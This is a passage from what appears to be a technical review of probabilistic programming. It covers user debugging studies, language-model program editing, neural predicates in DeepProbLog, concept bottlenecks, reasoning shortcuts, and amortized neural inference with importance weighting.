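None of these user studies had people predict from reading a program how an edit would change its conclusions, and then compared their predictions with the engine's results. A simple experiment could use the factory with two alarms and ask participants whether shielding the first machine's sensor makes a fault in the second machine more likely, less likely or neither. Until someone runs such tests, the claim that people can foresee the effects of their edits is based on intuition.

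### Finding and fixing faults

A wrong conclusion can come from the model, the coding of the data, or the inference algorithm, and *A Visual and Interactive IDE for Probabilistic Programming* describes how hard it is to tell which. In *Debugging Probabilistic Programs*, Nandi, Grossman and colleagues write that programmers may also overlook dependencies between random variables.

In *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging*, Nussbaumer, Böck and Cito (2025) gave faulty PyMC programs to 18 people with experience of probabilistic programming or Bayesian modelling. Eight were students who had taken a course, seven were researchers and three were practitioners. Each person worked on three programs in random order, with up to 30 minutes for each. For the first, they could use any existing resource, including search engines and ChatGPT. For the other two, they could also use a new debugger,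 InferLog Holmes, which plots the samples as they arrive, warns of likely problems and sometimes suggests new code.

| Program | Faults fixed without the debugger | Faults fixed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 67% | 92% |
| Signal detection | 6% | 69% |
| Coaching in eight schools | 6% | 75% |

The difference for the linear regression could easily be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. The middle column is evidence against the idea that people can readily repair these programs. Six people tried each program without the debugger. The reported averages and spreads imply that, on each of the two harder programs, five of the six fixed nothing and the sixth fixed a third of the faults.

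The eight-schools program shows what they were up against. It estimates how much coaching raised test scores at each school. The effect `theta` for a school comes from a bell curve with mean `mu` and spread `tau`, and a programmer can write this in two ways:

```
theta = sample(normal(mu, tau))      # original

z     = sample(normal(0, 1))         # repaired
theta = mu + tau * z
```

Both versions give `theta` the same distribution, so they encode the same assumptions about schools. In the original, however, a small `tau` confines every `theta` to a narrow region around `mu`, where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs much smaller steps than elsewhere. In the repaired version, the engine samples `z` instead, whose scale never changes. Checking whether the original describes schools correctly would not reveal the fault, because it does. The repaired version is also slightly harder to read.

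This supports the objection that experts must understand the inference algorithm as well as the model. The results in the last column partly answer it, since software can supply some of that knowledge. Within five minutes, 83% of people using the debugger had found a fault, against 6% of those working without it. But everyone worked without the debugger first, so some of the gain may come from practice. Nussbaumer and colleagues tried to allow for learning in a statistical model and still estimated that the debugger raised the chance of fixing a given fault by 39 to 49 percentage points. This estimate depends on an assumption about how much people learned between the first and second programs, because they got the debugger when they moved to the second. The debugger also had a warning designed for the problem in the eight-schools program, though the researchers added other faults so that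 the program matched the warning less closely.

Some participants seem to have fixed the programs without understanding the fix. One answered the suggestion to rewrite `theta` by saying, "Well let's try it out, when the tool says that". Another complained that the debugger recommended a new formulation without explaining what it would change. People can repair a sampler by following good advice, but that won't help them decide whether a model's assumptions are right.

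Another way to meet the objection is to design languages whose users don't need to understand the inference algorithm. Blackwell and colleagues argue that database users need languages with guaranteed accuracy, because they are unlikely to know the mathematics needed to diagnose a failed approximation. BayesDB, a system whose query language resembles the one database users already know, builds models from tables in restricted languages that allow exact inference. These restrictions mean that users can express fewer models, as with ProbLog.

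### Correcting a program without seeing the code

A language model can write and revise the code, so that people only have to say what is wrong. *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for soccer tactics. The user wears a mixed-reality headset, which adds virtual players to a real lawn, and acts out a tactic while explaining it aloud. A model that handles both images and text turns the recording into a program in Scenic, a probabilistic language for describing physical scenes. The user then sees a flow diagram of the program and watches a virtual player carry out the tactic with spoken commentary. If something is wrong, the user points to it and describes the problem, and the model rewrites the program.

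Twenty non-programmers with experience of competitive soccer each taught the system one of three tactics. Each could comment at most once on the system's flow diagram and once on the virtual player's performance. They scored the program for correctness and completeness before and after these comments. Correctness was the share of points that the virtual player earned on a checklist, which included actions such as passing to a teammate. Completeness was the share of steps and links in a participant's own sketched flow diagram that also appeared in the system's diagram.

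The first programs averaged 70% for correctness and 77% for completeness. Feedback raised completeness by a statistically significant 16.7 percentage points among the 12 people in that comparison. Correctness rose by 6.9 points among 18 people, which could be due to chance. The completeness score doesn't penalize extra, unwanted steps. Five participants said that the diagrams became hard to interpret as they grew, often because of redundant steps.

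Eighteen of the 20 participants said that correcting the system was easy, but seven did not improve their program on either measure. In four of these cases, the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system couldn't show the user which condition it was. Two people wanted the player to run along a curve, which the available commands did not allow. Another ended her feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model treated this as an instruction and cut the program short.

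So people without programming experience can inspect a program and improve it through conversation, at least when it is small and about something they know well. The study had no comparison group that asked the model to try again without feedback, so some of the improvement may not have come from the users' comments. It also tested very little probabilistic reasoning. The Scenic programs draw starting positions at random, such as placing a teammate between two and four metres ahead, but nobody had to interpret a posterior or change a prior.

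### Can people trust an explanation in plain language?

In the soccer system, the language model that writes the program also explains it in plain language, by adding sentences for the virtual player to say, such as "Lane to goal is clear, take the shot." All 20 participants found these commentaries easy to follow. But the system does not guarantee that the condition in the code checks whether the lane is clear. If the condition is wrong, the commentary may describe what the user wanted and hide the mistake.

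Kim and colleagues measured whether people liked the explanations but did not separately test whether the explanations were faithful to the code. None of the other user studies tested this either. In the debugging study, only one participant chose to ask a language model for help, so the study offers almost no evidence about how useful such help is.

Researchers could test faithfulness by planting an error in a program, such as a standard deviation of 9 where the author meant 3, and checking whether the explanation reports the number in the code or the one that makes sense. A harder test would ask the language model what follows from the program. A model that reads the alarm program might say that an alarm means the machine probably has a fault, when the engine computes the probability as 32%. Explanations of a program's conclusions should therefore take their figures from the engine.

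For some purposes, people may not need a language model. One participant in the traffic study wanted a plain-English sentence saying that the filter kept only the simulations in which the yellow car had collided before 22 seconds, with "yellow" and "22" editable. Ordinary software could write that sentence from the filter's settings by a fixed rule, and editing the sentence would change the filter.

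## Neural networks as parts of a probabilistic program

The alarm program's evidence is easy to use because `True` already means that the alarm went off. A factory camera produces millions of numbers, and no line of the program defines which pixel patterns count as smoke. A programmer could try to describe how each cause produces a picture and let the engine work backwards from the picture to the cause. This works for Captchas because websites draw them with fonts and distortions that a programmer can copy, but nobody can write down all the ways people draw a 3 or phrase a complaint. Neural networks learn such patterns from examples, so several languages now let a probabilistic program call a network. The network's weights are still hard to edit, so what people can edit depends on how much of the knowledge stays outside them.

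### Networks that supply distributions

In Pyro and a similar language, Edward, a network can compute the settings of a probability distribution. The main example in *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* is a variational autoencoder, a generative model of images. In the notation of the alarm program, it amounts to three lines:

```
z      = sample(normal(0, 1), size=4)
pixels = decoder(z)                      # a neural network
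observe(bernoulli(pixels), image)
```

The program draws four latent numbers. The decoder turns them into 784 probabilities, one for each pixel of a small image of a handwritten digit, and the last line compares these with a real image. A second network, the encoder, is the guide and estimates which values of `z` could have produced a given image. Training adjusts both networks together to raise the lower bound ℒ from variational inference.

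A person can edit the three lines, for example by giving `z` more numbers or a different prior. But the four numbers in `z` have no names. If someone moves the prior for the third one from 0 to 1, the program draws different digits, and the only way to learn how they differ is to look at them. The study concludes that the parameters of a network are "just as opaque" inside a probabilistic program as outside it.

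These languages can also treat the weights as latent variables with priors. After inference, the user draws several networks from the posterior and combines their predictions, which gives a better idea of how uncertain a prediction is. This doesn't help people edit the model, since they have no opinion about what the prior should be for one weight among thousands.

People can edit more of the program if it keeps some named variables of its own. An engineer could write `fault = sample(bernoulli(0.02))` and pass `fault` to the decoder along with `z`, so that the program describes photographs of faulty and healthy machines. She could then change the 2% as before. However, `fault` would represent actual faults only if some of the training photographs were labeled to show which machines were faulty.

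### Networks that supply facts

DeepProbLog, introduced in *DeepProbLog* (2018), extends ProbLog, the language of facts and rules with probabilities in front of them. It lets a network supply the probability in front of a fact. Such a fact is a neural predicate. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, describe the language in detail and use the addition of handwritten digits as their main example:

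```
nn(reader, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image, D).
addition(Left, Right, Sum) :- digit(Left, A), digit(Right, B), Sum is A + B.
```

In the first line, the network `reader` takes an image and gives a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. The second line is a rule that two images add up to `Sum` if their digits do. Once the network has produced its probabilities, the program is an ordinary ProbLog program.

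Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.8 probability of being a 3 and a 0.2 probability of being an 8, and gives the second image a 0.9 probability of being a 5 and a 0.1 probability of being a 0.

| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 13 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 8 |

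Two of the four combinations give 8, so P(sum = 8) = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

The training data contain pairs of images and their sums, but no labels for the individual digits. If the correct sum here is 8, training should raise the logarithm of 0.74. Write *a*ᵢ for the probability that the first digit is *i*, and *b*ᵢ for the second. Then

∂ log P / ∂*a*₃ = *b*₅ / P = 0.9 / 0.74 = 1.22

∂ log P / ∂*a*₈ = *b*₀ / P = 0.1 / 0.74 = 0.14

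Raising either probability would make a sum of 8 more likely, but raising *a*₃ would help about nine times as much. The ten probabilities must also add up to 1. The network ensures this with a softmax, which takes one unrestricted score *s*ᵢ for each digit and makes the probabilities proportional to e^(*s*ᵢ). For these scores, the derivative simplifies to

∂ log P / ∂*s*ᵢ = P(first digit is *i* | sum is 8) − *a*ᵢ

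Given a sum of 8, the probability that the first digit is a 3 is 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.973. The gradient for the score of "3" is therefore 0.973 − 0.8 = 0.173, and for "8" it is 0.027 − 0.2 = −0.173. The chain rule carries these numbers back to every weight *θ* in the network:

∂ log P / ∂*θ* = Σᵢ (∂ log P / ∂*s*ᵢ) · (∂*s*ᵢ / ∂*θ*)

The posterior takes the place of the missing label. At the start of training, when the network assigns every digit the same probability, a sum of 8 rules out only 9 for each digit. But a sum of 0 means that both digits are 0, and once the network recognises zeros, the sum gives the other digit in any pair that contains one.

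Manhaeve and colleagues compared this program with an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly from both images.

| Training pairs | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The advantage is largest when data are scarce, because DeepProbLog doesn't have to learn addition. However, the last figure is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

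A programmer can still edit the rules after training. Manhaeve and colleagues changed the program to add two-digit numbers and kept the network they had trained on single digits. Without further training, the program got 93.4% of the sums right. To make it multiply instead, a programmer would only have to replace the plus sign.

A programmer can also add a line describing how the data were produced, as the satellite analyst did for clerks who enter hours. In one experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 80% of the sums in the training data with random numbers. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 8.8% and the original program's to 46.4%. A version of the program with an added rule that some labels are random reached 73.2%, and it estimated the share of random labels at 80.3%.

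Neural predicates can also handle text. For short arithmetic problems with sentences such as "Robert has 12 books", networks read the text and choose the order of the numbers and the operations, and the program calculates the result. Together they answered up to 96.5% of the problems correctly.

### Concepts that a person can overwrite

A concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, splits a network into two parts. The first part, *g*, takes an image *x* and fills a layer whose units have names. The second part, *f*, computes the answer from those named values alone:

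*c* = *g*(*x*),  answer = *f*(*c*)

People label the concepts in the training images, and training penalises wrong concepts as well as wrong answers. After training, a person can correct a wrong concept value and have the second part recompute the answer.

For example, a model that looks for faulty machines might use the concepts `smoke` and `leak`. Its second part might calculate 4 × smoke + 2 × leak − 3 and turn the result into a probability with the logistic formula. Given a photograph of harmless steam, the first part outputs 0.9 for `smoke` and 0.1 for `leak`, so the second part gives a 69% probability of a fault. If an engineer recognises the steam and sets `smoke` to 0, the probability falls to 6%.

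Her correction applies only to this photograph. The network's weights haven't changed, so it will mistake the next cloud of steam for smoke too. If she changes the 4 in the formula, she affects every photograph, much as she would by editing a rule in DeepProbLog. In a standard concept bottleneck model, overwriting one concept also leaves the others unchanged. Ruling out smoke leaves `leak` at 0.1, whereas ruling out a heat wave in the alarm program made a fault more likely.

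Concept values can also carry information beyond what their names describe, which is called concept leakage. Suppose old machines fail more often, and the first part has learned to output 0.9 for smoke around an old machine and 0.8 around a new one. The second part can learn to infer the machine's age from the difference. An engineer who confirms the smoke by typing 1 in both cases erases that information, so a correct edit may make the answer worse. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would remove most of this hidden information, but it would make training harder.

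### Training through discrete choices

Training uses the gradient, which measures how much the answer would change if a number changed slightly. Rounding can erase the effect of a small change, since 0.80 and 0.81 both become 1. Any program that branches can have the same problem. If the digit program acted only on the most probable digit, raising *a*₃ from 0.80 to 0.81 would not change the predicted sum, so the gradient would be zero.

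One remedy is to replace each sudden jump with a gradual slope, but this can mislead training. *NeST* (Pfanschilling, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that returns 1 when *x* is below 5, 2 when *x* is between 5 and 10, and 0 from 10 upwards. The smoothed version returns about 1 at *x* = 10, halfway between 2 and 0. If 1 is the desired answer, training can leave *x* at 10, although the real program returns 0 there.

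The probability of an outcome often changes smoothly even when the outcome itself jumps. DeepProbLog relies on this when it adds up the combinations that give 8 instead of choosing one. NeST does the same for programs with ordinary branches and recursion. It is a compiler, which means that it translates programs from one language into another. The user writes a short program that describes how to generate data, and NeST produces code for PyTorch or Julia that calculates the exact probability of any given result. In its language, digit addition takes one line besides a declaration of the network:

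```
mNISTAdd im1 im2 = classifyMNIST im1 + classifyMNIST im2
```

The generated code loops over the ten possible first digits and adds up the products, as in the worked example. People read and edit the short program and can ignore the generated code.

NeST checks each program before translating it and rejects any it has no suitable method for. Its language also has no variables, so a program cannot draw a random value once and use it in two places. An engineer with two machines could not write one line for the heat wave and refer to it in both alarms. She would have to describe both alarms twice, once with a heat wave and once without. If she wrote a random draw in each alarm instead, the program would have two unrelated heat waves. Pfanschilling and colleagues introduced the restriction to keep inference fast and exact, and they don't know how much of it is necessary.

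### The cost of exact answers

Adding up every combination becomes expensive quickly. Two one-digit numbers have 100 combinations of digits, but two four-digit numbers involve eight images and 10⁸ combinations. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a review of systems that combine networks with rules, give the general formula. The probability of an answer *y* for an input *x* is

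*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*), summed over every combination of concepts *c* that yields *y* under the rules

The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of concepts, and no known method avoids this for all possible rules.

Many rules have a structure that makes the sum much faster to compute. When people add on paper, the units column affects the tens column only through whether they carry a 1. The units column has 100 pairs of digits, and each of the other three columns has at most 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. A program that worked column by column would have to consider at most 700 combinations instead of 100 million.

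Probabilistic circuits exploit this kind of structure. A circuit is a diagram of additions and multiplications that calculates each intermediate result once and reuses it wherever needed. DeepProbLog converts its rules into such a circuit before it calculates anything, and this conversion is often the slow part. For one-digit addition, Manhaeve and colleagues measured 0.01 seconds to prepare the circuit and 0.002 seconds to run the network and the circuit. For a simplified poker game, their largest program, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds.

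The program can store a circuit and reuse it with new probabilities. One-digit addition needs only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum. Editing the rules requires new circuits but no new training, as long as the concepts stay the same. However, some sets of rules have no compact circuit, so the worst case remains.

Other systems reduce the computation by approximating or avoiding the sum, but some of these methods make the rules less useful to an editor. Abductive learning, for instance, looks for one combination of concepts that fits the known answer and is close to the network's current prediction, and trains the network on it. This can be faster, but the training is more likely to get stuck on a poor solution.

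Fuzzy logic replaces true and false with degrees of truth. It avoids the sum too, but two rules that mean the same in ordinary logic can give different results. A common version multiplies degrees to express "and", so if `smoke` is true to degree 0.8, "smoke and smoke" is true only to degree 0.64. Rewriting a rule in a logically equivalent form could therefore change the program's conclusions.

A third method, the semantic loss, uses the rules only as a penalty during training. The trained network then runs without the rules, which is fast, but it may break them on new data. Because the knowledge is now stored in the weights, editing a rule has no effect until someone retrains the network.

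### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network can also learn to give the right final answers even though its concepts don't match their names. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. In a simple case, the network is given two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the training labels record only whether the two bits differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still matches every label.

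| True bits | Do they differ? | Network's bits | Do those differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 1, 1 | no |
| 0, 1 | yes | 1, 0 | yes |
| 1, 0 | yes | 0, 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | no | 0, 0 | no |

The program labels every case correctly even though the network misclassifies every bit. More data of the same kind would not help, because the table already contains every possible case.

The number of shortcuts depends on how the network processes its input. If it processes both bits at once, it could map the four true combinations to concepts in 4⁴ = 256 ways. Sixteen of these mappings give the right labels, but 15 of them are shortcuts. If it processes each bit separately, the only shortcut is the swap in the table.

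Full digit addition has no shortcuts when the network classifies each image separately. If the network reads the digit *d* as *e*, it predicts a sum of 2*e* for two images of *d*, which equals the correct sum 2*d* only if *e* = *d*. This guarantee no longer holds when some pairs are missing from the data. If the only training examples were 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right.

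This problem especially affects people who edit the rules. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving system with the rule that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should. If somebody then adapts the program for an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the new rule is correct but the ambulance drives on when there are people in the road. The shortcut also makes the original car's explanation wrong, because the car would stop for a pedestrian and report a red light.

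Shortcuts appear in practice as well as in theory. In one of Manhaeve and colleagues' experiments, two networks each had to classify one of two coins in a picture as heads or tails, trained only on whether the coins showed the same side. Of 100 training runs, 56 reached no solution, 33 reached one that fitted the labels but gave the classes unintended meanings, such as heads and tails swapped, and 11 reached the intended one. With ten additional examples that also gave the side of one coin, 92% of runs reached the intended solution.

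*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes networks that swap concepts in this way from networks that satisfy the rules trivially. Manhaeve and colleagues had found a trivial solution when they gave DeepProbLog three images, the third showing the sum of the first two. The network soon classified every image as a 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 is always correct. To prevent this, they added a term to the training objective that rewards using all ten digits about equally often. The network still collapsed at a low setting of this term, but consistently learned the right digits at a high one.

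The accuracy of the final answers cannot reveal a shortcut, so researchers also look for shortcuts in the task itself. Before anyone trains a network, the tool countrss can estimate how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, meaning ways of exchanging concepts that leave every answer unchanged. It proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so an efficient method for all tasks probably doesn't exist. Checking every pair of concepts for a possible swap can miss shortcuts, because some tasks allow no swaps but allow longer cycles, in which A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A.

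### How far labels and other remedies help

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, get good results from very few labels. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the average list for the labelled examples of a concept serves as its prototype. The probability of a concept then falls with the squared distance between a new image and the prototype:

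*p*(*c* | *x*) ∝ exp(−‖*z* − prototype of *c*‖²)

where *z* is the list of numbers for the new image. With one labelled example for each concept, they raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for the concepts, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100%, from 4% to 96% on a version of digit addition that is prone to shortcuts. On a task with patterns of geometric shapes, the score rose from 25% to 94%.

These are large gains for very little labelling, but they depend on images of the same concept looking alike to the network, which is truer of handwritten digits and simple shapes than of street scenes. Marconato and colleagues compared published results for ten remedies. On BDD-OIA, a benchmark of dashboard-camera images, researchers had tried four methods, including prototypes and ordinary concept labels, and none removed every shortcut.

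In the worst case, ruling out all shortcuts requires labels for every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can get the labelled combinations right and the others wrong. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, there are about a million combinations. Processing each object separately greatly reduces this number, but the system must first find the objects in the picture.

More detailed answers can also help. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on the product of two digits as well as the sum. They claim that this would rule out all shortcuts in their example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, but a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets both the sums and the products right. Adding a third label for whether the first digit is larger would rule out all shortcuts in this example.

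When some shortcuts remain, current systems tend to be very confident about the affected concepts, when they could at least report uncertainty. Part of the reason is the assumption that the concepts are independent once the image is known, which makes exact inference tractable. In the two-bit task, suppose the images show 1 and 0. A network that can't distinguish the correct reading from the swapped one should give "1, 0" and "0, 1" a probability of one half each. With independent bits, it can only give each bit a probability of one half. All four pairs, including "0, 0" and "1, 1", then have a probability of a quarter, so the program predicts that the bits differ with a probability of only 50%. Training penalises this and pushes the network towards one confident reading, which may be the wrong one.

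The bears method trains several networks, usually five to ten, and pushes them toward different solutions. If they all give the right final answers but disagree about pedestrians and red lights, a user knows not to trust those two concepts. The system can then ask people to label the uncertain concepts first, which takes fewer labels than choosing at random. Agreement is weaker evidence that a concept is right, because the networks may all have found the same shortcut.

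A person can sometimes correct the names after training. If a network has swapped 0 and 1, a few labelled images will show this, and exchanging the two names in the program fixes every rule that uses them. If the network labels both pedestrians and red lights `red_light`, renaming can't separate them, and someone has to retrain the network.

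## Neural networks that do the inference for a readable model

When a network is part of a program, people cannot edit the knowledge in its weights. But a network can also stay outside the program and do only the inference. The program then states every assumption about alarms, faults and heat waves, and the network learns to work backwards from the data to their probable causes. Training the network takes a lot of computing, but it can then process each new dataset almost instantly. This is called amortized inference because the computing used for training is spread over many datasets.

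### Learning to run a program backwards

The program supplies the training data. Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, set out the procedure for universal languages such as Church:

1. Replace every `observe` with `sample`, so that the program makes up its own data.
2. Run the program many times and record the latent variables *x* and the data *y* from each run.
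3. Train a network *q*(*x* | *y*) to minimise the average of −log *q*(*x* | *y*), which rewards it for giving a high probability to the latent values that produced each dataset.
4. Give the network the real data.

A million runs of the alarm program would include about 57,000 alarms, some 18,000 of them with a fault. If the network gives a fault probability *q* after an alarm, its average loss on these runs is

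−0.317 log *q* − 0.683 log(1 − *q*)

The loss is 0.80 at *q* = 0.1 and 0.69 at *q* = 0.5. It is lowest, at 0.62, when *q* = 0.317, which is the posterior. Nobody had to calculate the posterior to get this answer. In general,

average of −log *q*(*x* | *y*) = average over *y* of KL(posterior ‖ *q*) + a constant

so the loss is lowest when *q* matches the posterior for every dataset.

Variational inference minimises KL in the opposite direction, which gives a different result when *q* is too simple to match the posterior. For the alarm program, the best variational fit with independent causes gave a fault a probability of only 0.163. A network trained on simulated runs would give the correct 0.317 even if it treated the causes as independent, though it would still overestimate the chance that both are present. Training on simulated runs also discourages the network from ruling anything out,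 because −log *q* becomes very large when a run contains something to which the network gave almost no probability.

In a universal language, the number of latent variables can differ from run to run, so Le and colleagues let the program determine the shape of the network. A central network tracks the choices made so far, and each `sample` statement has its own small layer that proposes a value. They called this inference compilation because it turns a program into a network trained for that program. One such network learned to find clusters in simulated points without being told how many there were. It also accurately counted and located people, cats and bicycles in real photographs when given the output of an object detector.

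### Correcting the network's answers

The network's answers are approximate, but importance sampling can correct them if the program can compute its score, *p*(*x*, *y*). The engine uses the network as the proposal and gives each draw the weight *w* = *p*(*x*, *y*) / *q*(*x* | *y*). For the alarm program, the weights correct the mistake about the two causes. The last column shows each weight divided by the average weight.

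| Fault | Heat wave | Network's probability | Posterior | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.178 | 0.033 | 0.18 |
| yes | no | 0.139 | 0.285 | 2.04 |
| no | yes | 0.383 | 0.528 | 1.38 |
| no | no | 0.300 | 0.155 | 0.52 |

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size measures how much information remains:

*n*eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

If the network is perfect, all weights are equal and *n*eff equals the number of draws. Here, 1,000 draws give an *n*eff of about 717. If a few draws have nearly all the weight, *n*eff falls close to 1 and the corrected answer is unreliable.

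In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) used this method to infer the masses, spins and positions of merging black holes from 42 real detections. They drew 100,000 samples for each event and tried two physical models of the signal. The median effective sample size was 10.9% of the draws with one model and 4.4% with the other, about a hundred times better than with standard samplers. Inference with the slower model took about ten hours per event, compared with several months for a standard sampler.

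Low values also helped identify failures. For a stretch of data with a burst of detector noise and no signal, the effective sample size was about 0.001% of the draws. It was about 0.01% for data that the researchers had altered to mislead the network. A low value alone does not identify the cause, however. Some events had low values because their masses lay near the edge of the range used in training.

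### Inverting a particle-physics simulator

The best-known early large-scale demonstration is *Etalumis* (Baydin, Shao and colleagues, 2019), which used Sherpa, a particle-physics simulator with nearly a million lines of C++. Baydin and colleagues intercepted the simulator's requests for random numbers and treated each one as a `sample` statement, rather than rewriting the simulator in a probabilistic language. This gave them about 25,000 latent variables.

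They simulated the decay of the tau, a heavy relative of the electron, and what a simplified detector would record. They trained a network with about 172 million weights on 15 million runs (1.7 terabytes of data), using up to 1,024 computers at once.

For the quantities Baydin and colleagues compared in a test decay, the network's proposals led to much the same posterior as Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC took 115 hours on one computer and the network took 30 minutes on 24, so the wait was 230 times shorter. Total computer time fell about tenfold, and neither figure includes training the network. The test decay was simulated, so the experiment showed that the network could invert Sherpa, but it did not test how well Sherpa describes real collisions.

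### Networks and samplers in 2026

Current software such as *BayesFlow 2* needs only a program that can simulate data, even if nobody can calculate the probability of those data. At StanCon 2026, a conference for Stan users, the statistician Paul-Christian Bürkner, one of BayesFlow's developers, named such models as the main use for amortized inference. He expects MCMC to remain more accurate and trustworthy wherever it can run, according to *Amortized Inference & GPUs for Stan* (2026), an episode of the Learning Bayesian Statistics podcast recorded at the conference. The models that most need a network are also the hardest to check, because without a computable score neither exact importance weights nor ordinary MCMC is available. Stan's developers, meanwhile, are trying to speed up sampling by running the whole algorithm on graphics processors, which currently only calculate the score.

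*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches for models with a computable score. The procedure compares a summary of the real data with summaries of the simulated data. If the real data look typical, it accepts the network's answer. Otherwise it applies importance weights to the network's draws, and if a few weights dominate, it runs MCMC starting from those draws.

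| Model | Datasets | Network accepted | Weights accepted | MCMC accepted | Unresolved | Total time | MCMC alone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 min | 85 min |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 min | 688 min |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 min | 2,217 min |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 min | 11,594 min |

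The total times include training. The last model, which describes how people gather evidence before making a choice, took 11 hours instead of an estimated eight days. Most of that time went on the 675 datasets that needed MCMC. The datasets for the first model came from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training, and the procedure accepted the network's own answer for only about half of them.

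HSSM, a toolbox from Brown University for cognitive scientists, trains a network to calculate the likelihood of a person's choice and reaction time for given settings of a decision model. PyMC or another sampler then computes the posterior. *Hierarchical Sequential Sampling Modeling* (Learning Bayesian Statistics, 2026) explains that researchers can reuse this network when they change the prior, group people into populations or make one of the settings depend on other variables. But they don't get an instant answer, because a sampler has to run for every dataset.

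### When an edit makes the network out of date

The alarm program doesn't store the probability 0.317, but a trained network does store it, in its weights. If the engineer fits the heat shield and updates the program to match, the probability of a fault after an alarm should rise to 0.648. The old network will still output 0.317, without warning. Li and colleagues' first check would not catch this, because a sounding alarm is an ordinary observation under both versions of the program. The software therefore has to stop using the network's uncorrected outputs after an edit.

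Importance weights can often correct for the mismatch between the old network and the edited program. If the engine scores the old network's draws with the edited program, it recovers 0.648, with an effective sample size of about 507 from 1,000 draws. More than half of the draws contain a heat wave without a fault, and these now get almost no weight.

This fails if the old network rarely proposes explanations that are likely under the edited program. Suppose a typing error had set the probability of a fault to 1 in 100,000 instead of 2%, and the engineer corrects it after training. After an alarm, the old network proposes a fault only about once in 4,400 draws, so a set of 1,000 draws has an 80% chance of containing none. All the draws in such a set have equal weights, so the effective sample size is 1,000 even though the estimated probability of a fault is zero instead of 0.317. In the remaining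 cases, one or two draws with a fault usually outweigh all the others and the effective sample size falls to 2 or 3, which exposes the problem. Training encourages a network to cover every explanation that is possible under the original program, but it doesn't ensure that the network adequately covers those that are likely after an edit.

If the edit changes only the prior, simple arithmetic is sometimes enough:

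new posterior ∝ old posterior × new prior / old prior

When the engineer doubles the prior for faults to 4%, reweighting the draws turns 0.317 into the correct 0.487. Reweighting becomes unreliable when the two priors differ greatly. *PriorGuide* (Yang, Rissanen and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts diffusion models, which are networks that produce a draw by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. At each step, the method nudges the draw towards values that the new prior favours. This requires no retraining, but it takes extra computing for each dataset, and the new prior has to stay within the range that the network saw in training. *Spectra* (2026) replaces the approximate nudge with an exact formula for certain kinds of prior change, and was accurate on six benchmarks even when the prior changed greatly. Neither method would help with the heat shield, which changes how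 causes produce data.

Retraining works for any edit that leaves the program able to simulate data. Based on Li and colleagues' tests, it would take between one and 85 minutes, which is tolerable for an occasional correction but awkward for an analyst who wants to try 20 versions in an afternoon. For a simulator as large as Sherpa, it would be a major project. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) proposes updating the old weights with a limited number of runs of the changed program. This requires the latent variables and data format to stay the same, so it does not cover edits that add a new cause.

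Developers can also prepare for edits by training one network on many versions of a program and telling it which version produced each dataset. *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2023) used this approach to compare 162,000 approximate posteriors, applying 20 separately trained networks to each of 8,100 variations of the prior and data. The user can then change a prior and see the result at once, provided the training included that kind of change.

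*Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) goes further by giving the network a description of the model along with the data. The description lists the type and settings of the prior and of the likelihood for each observation. A single network with 4.55 million weights handles different kinds of priors and likelihoods. It was trained on models with up to 16 latent variables. With importance weights added, it matched much longer runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

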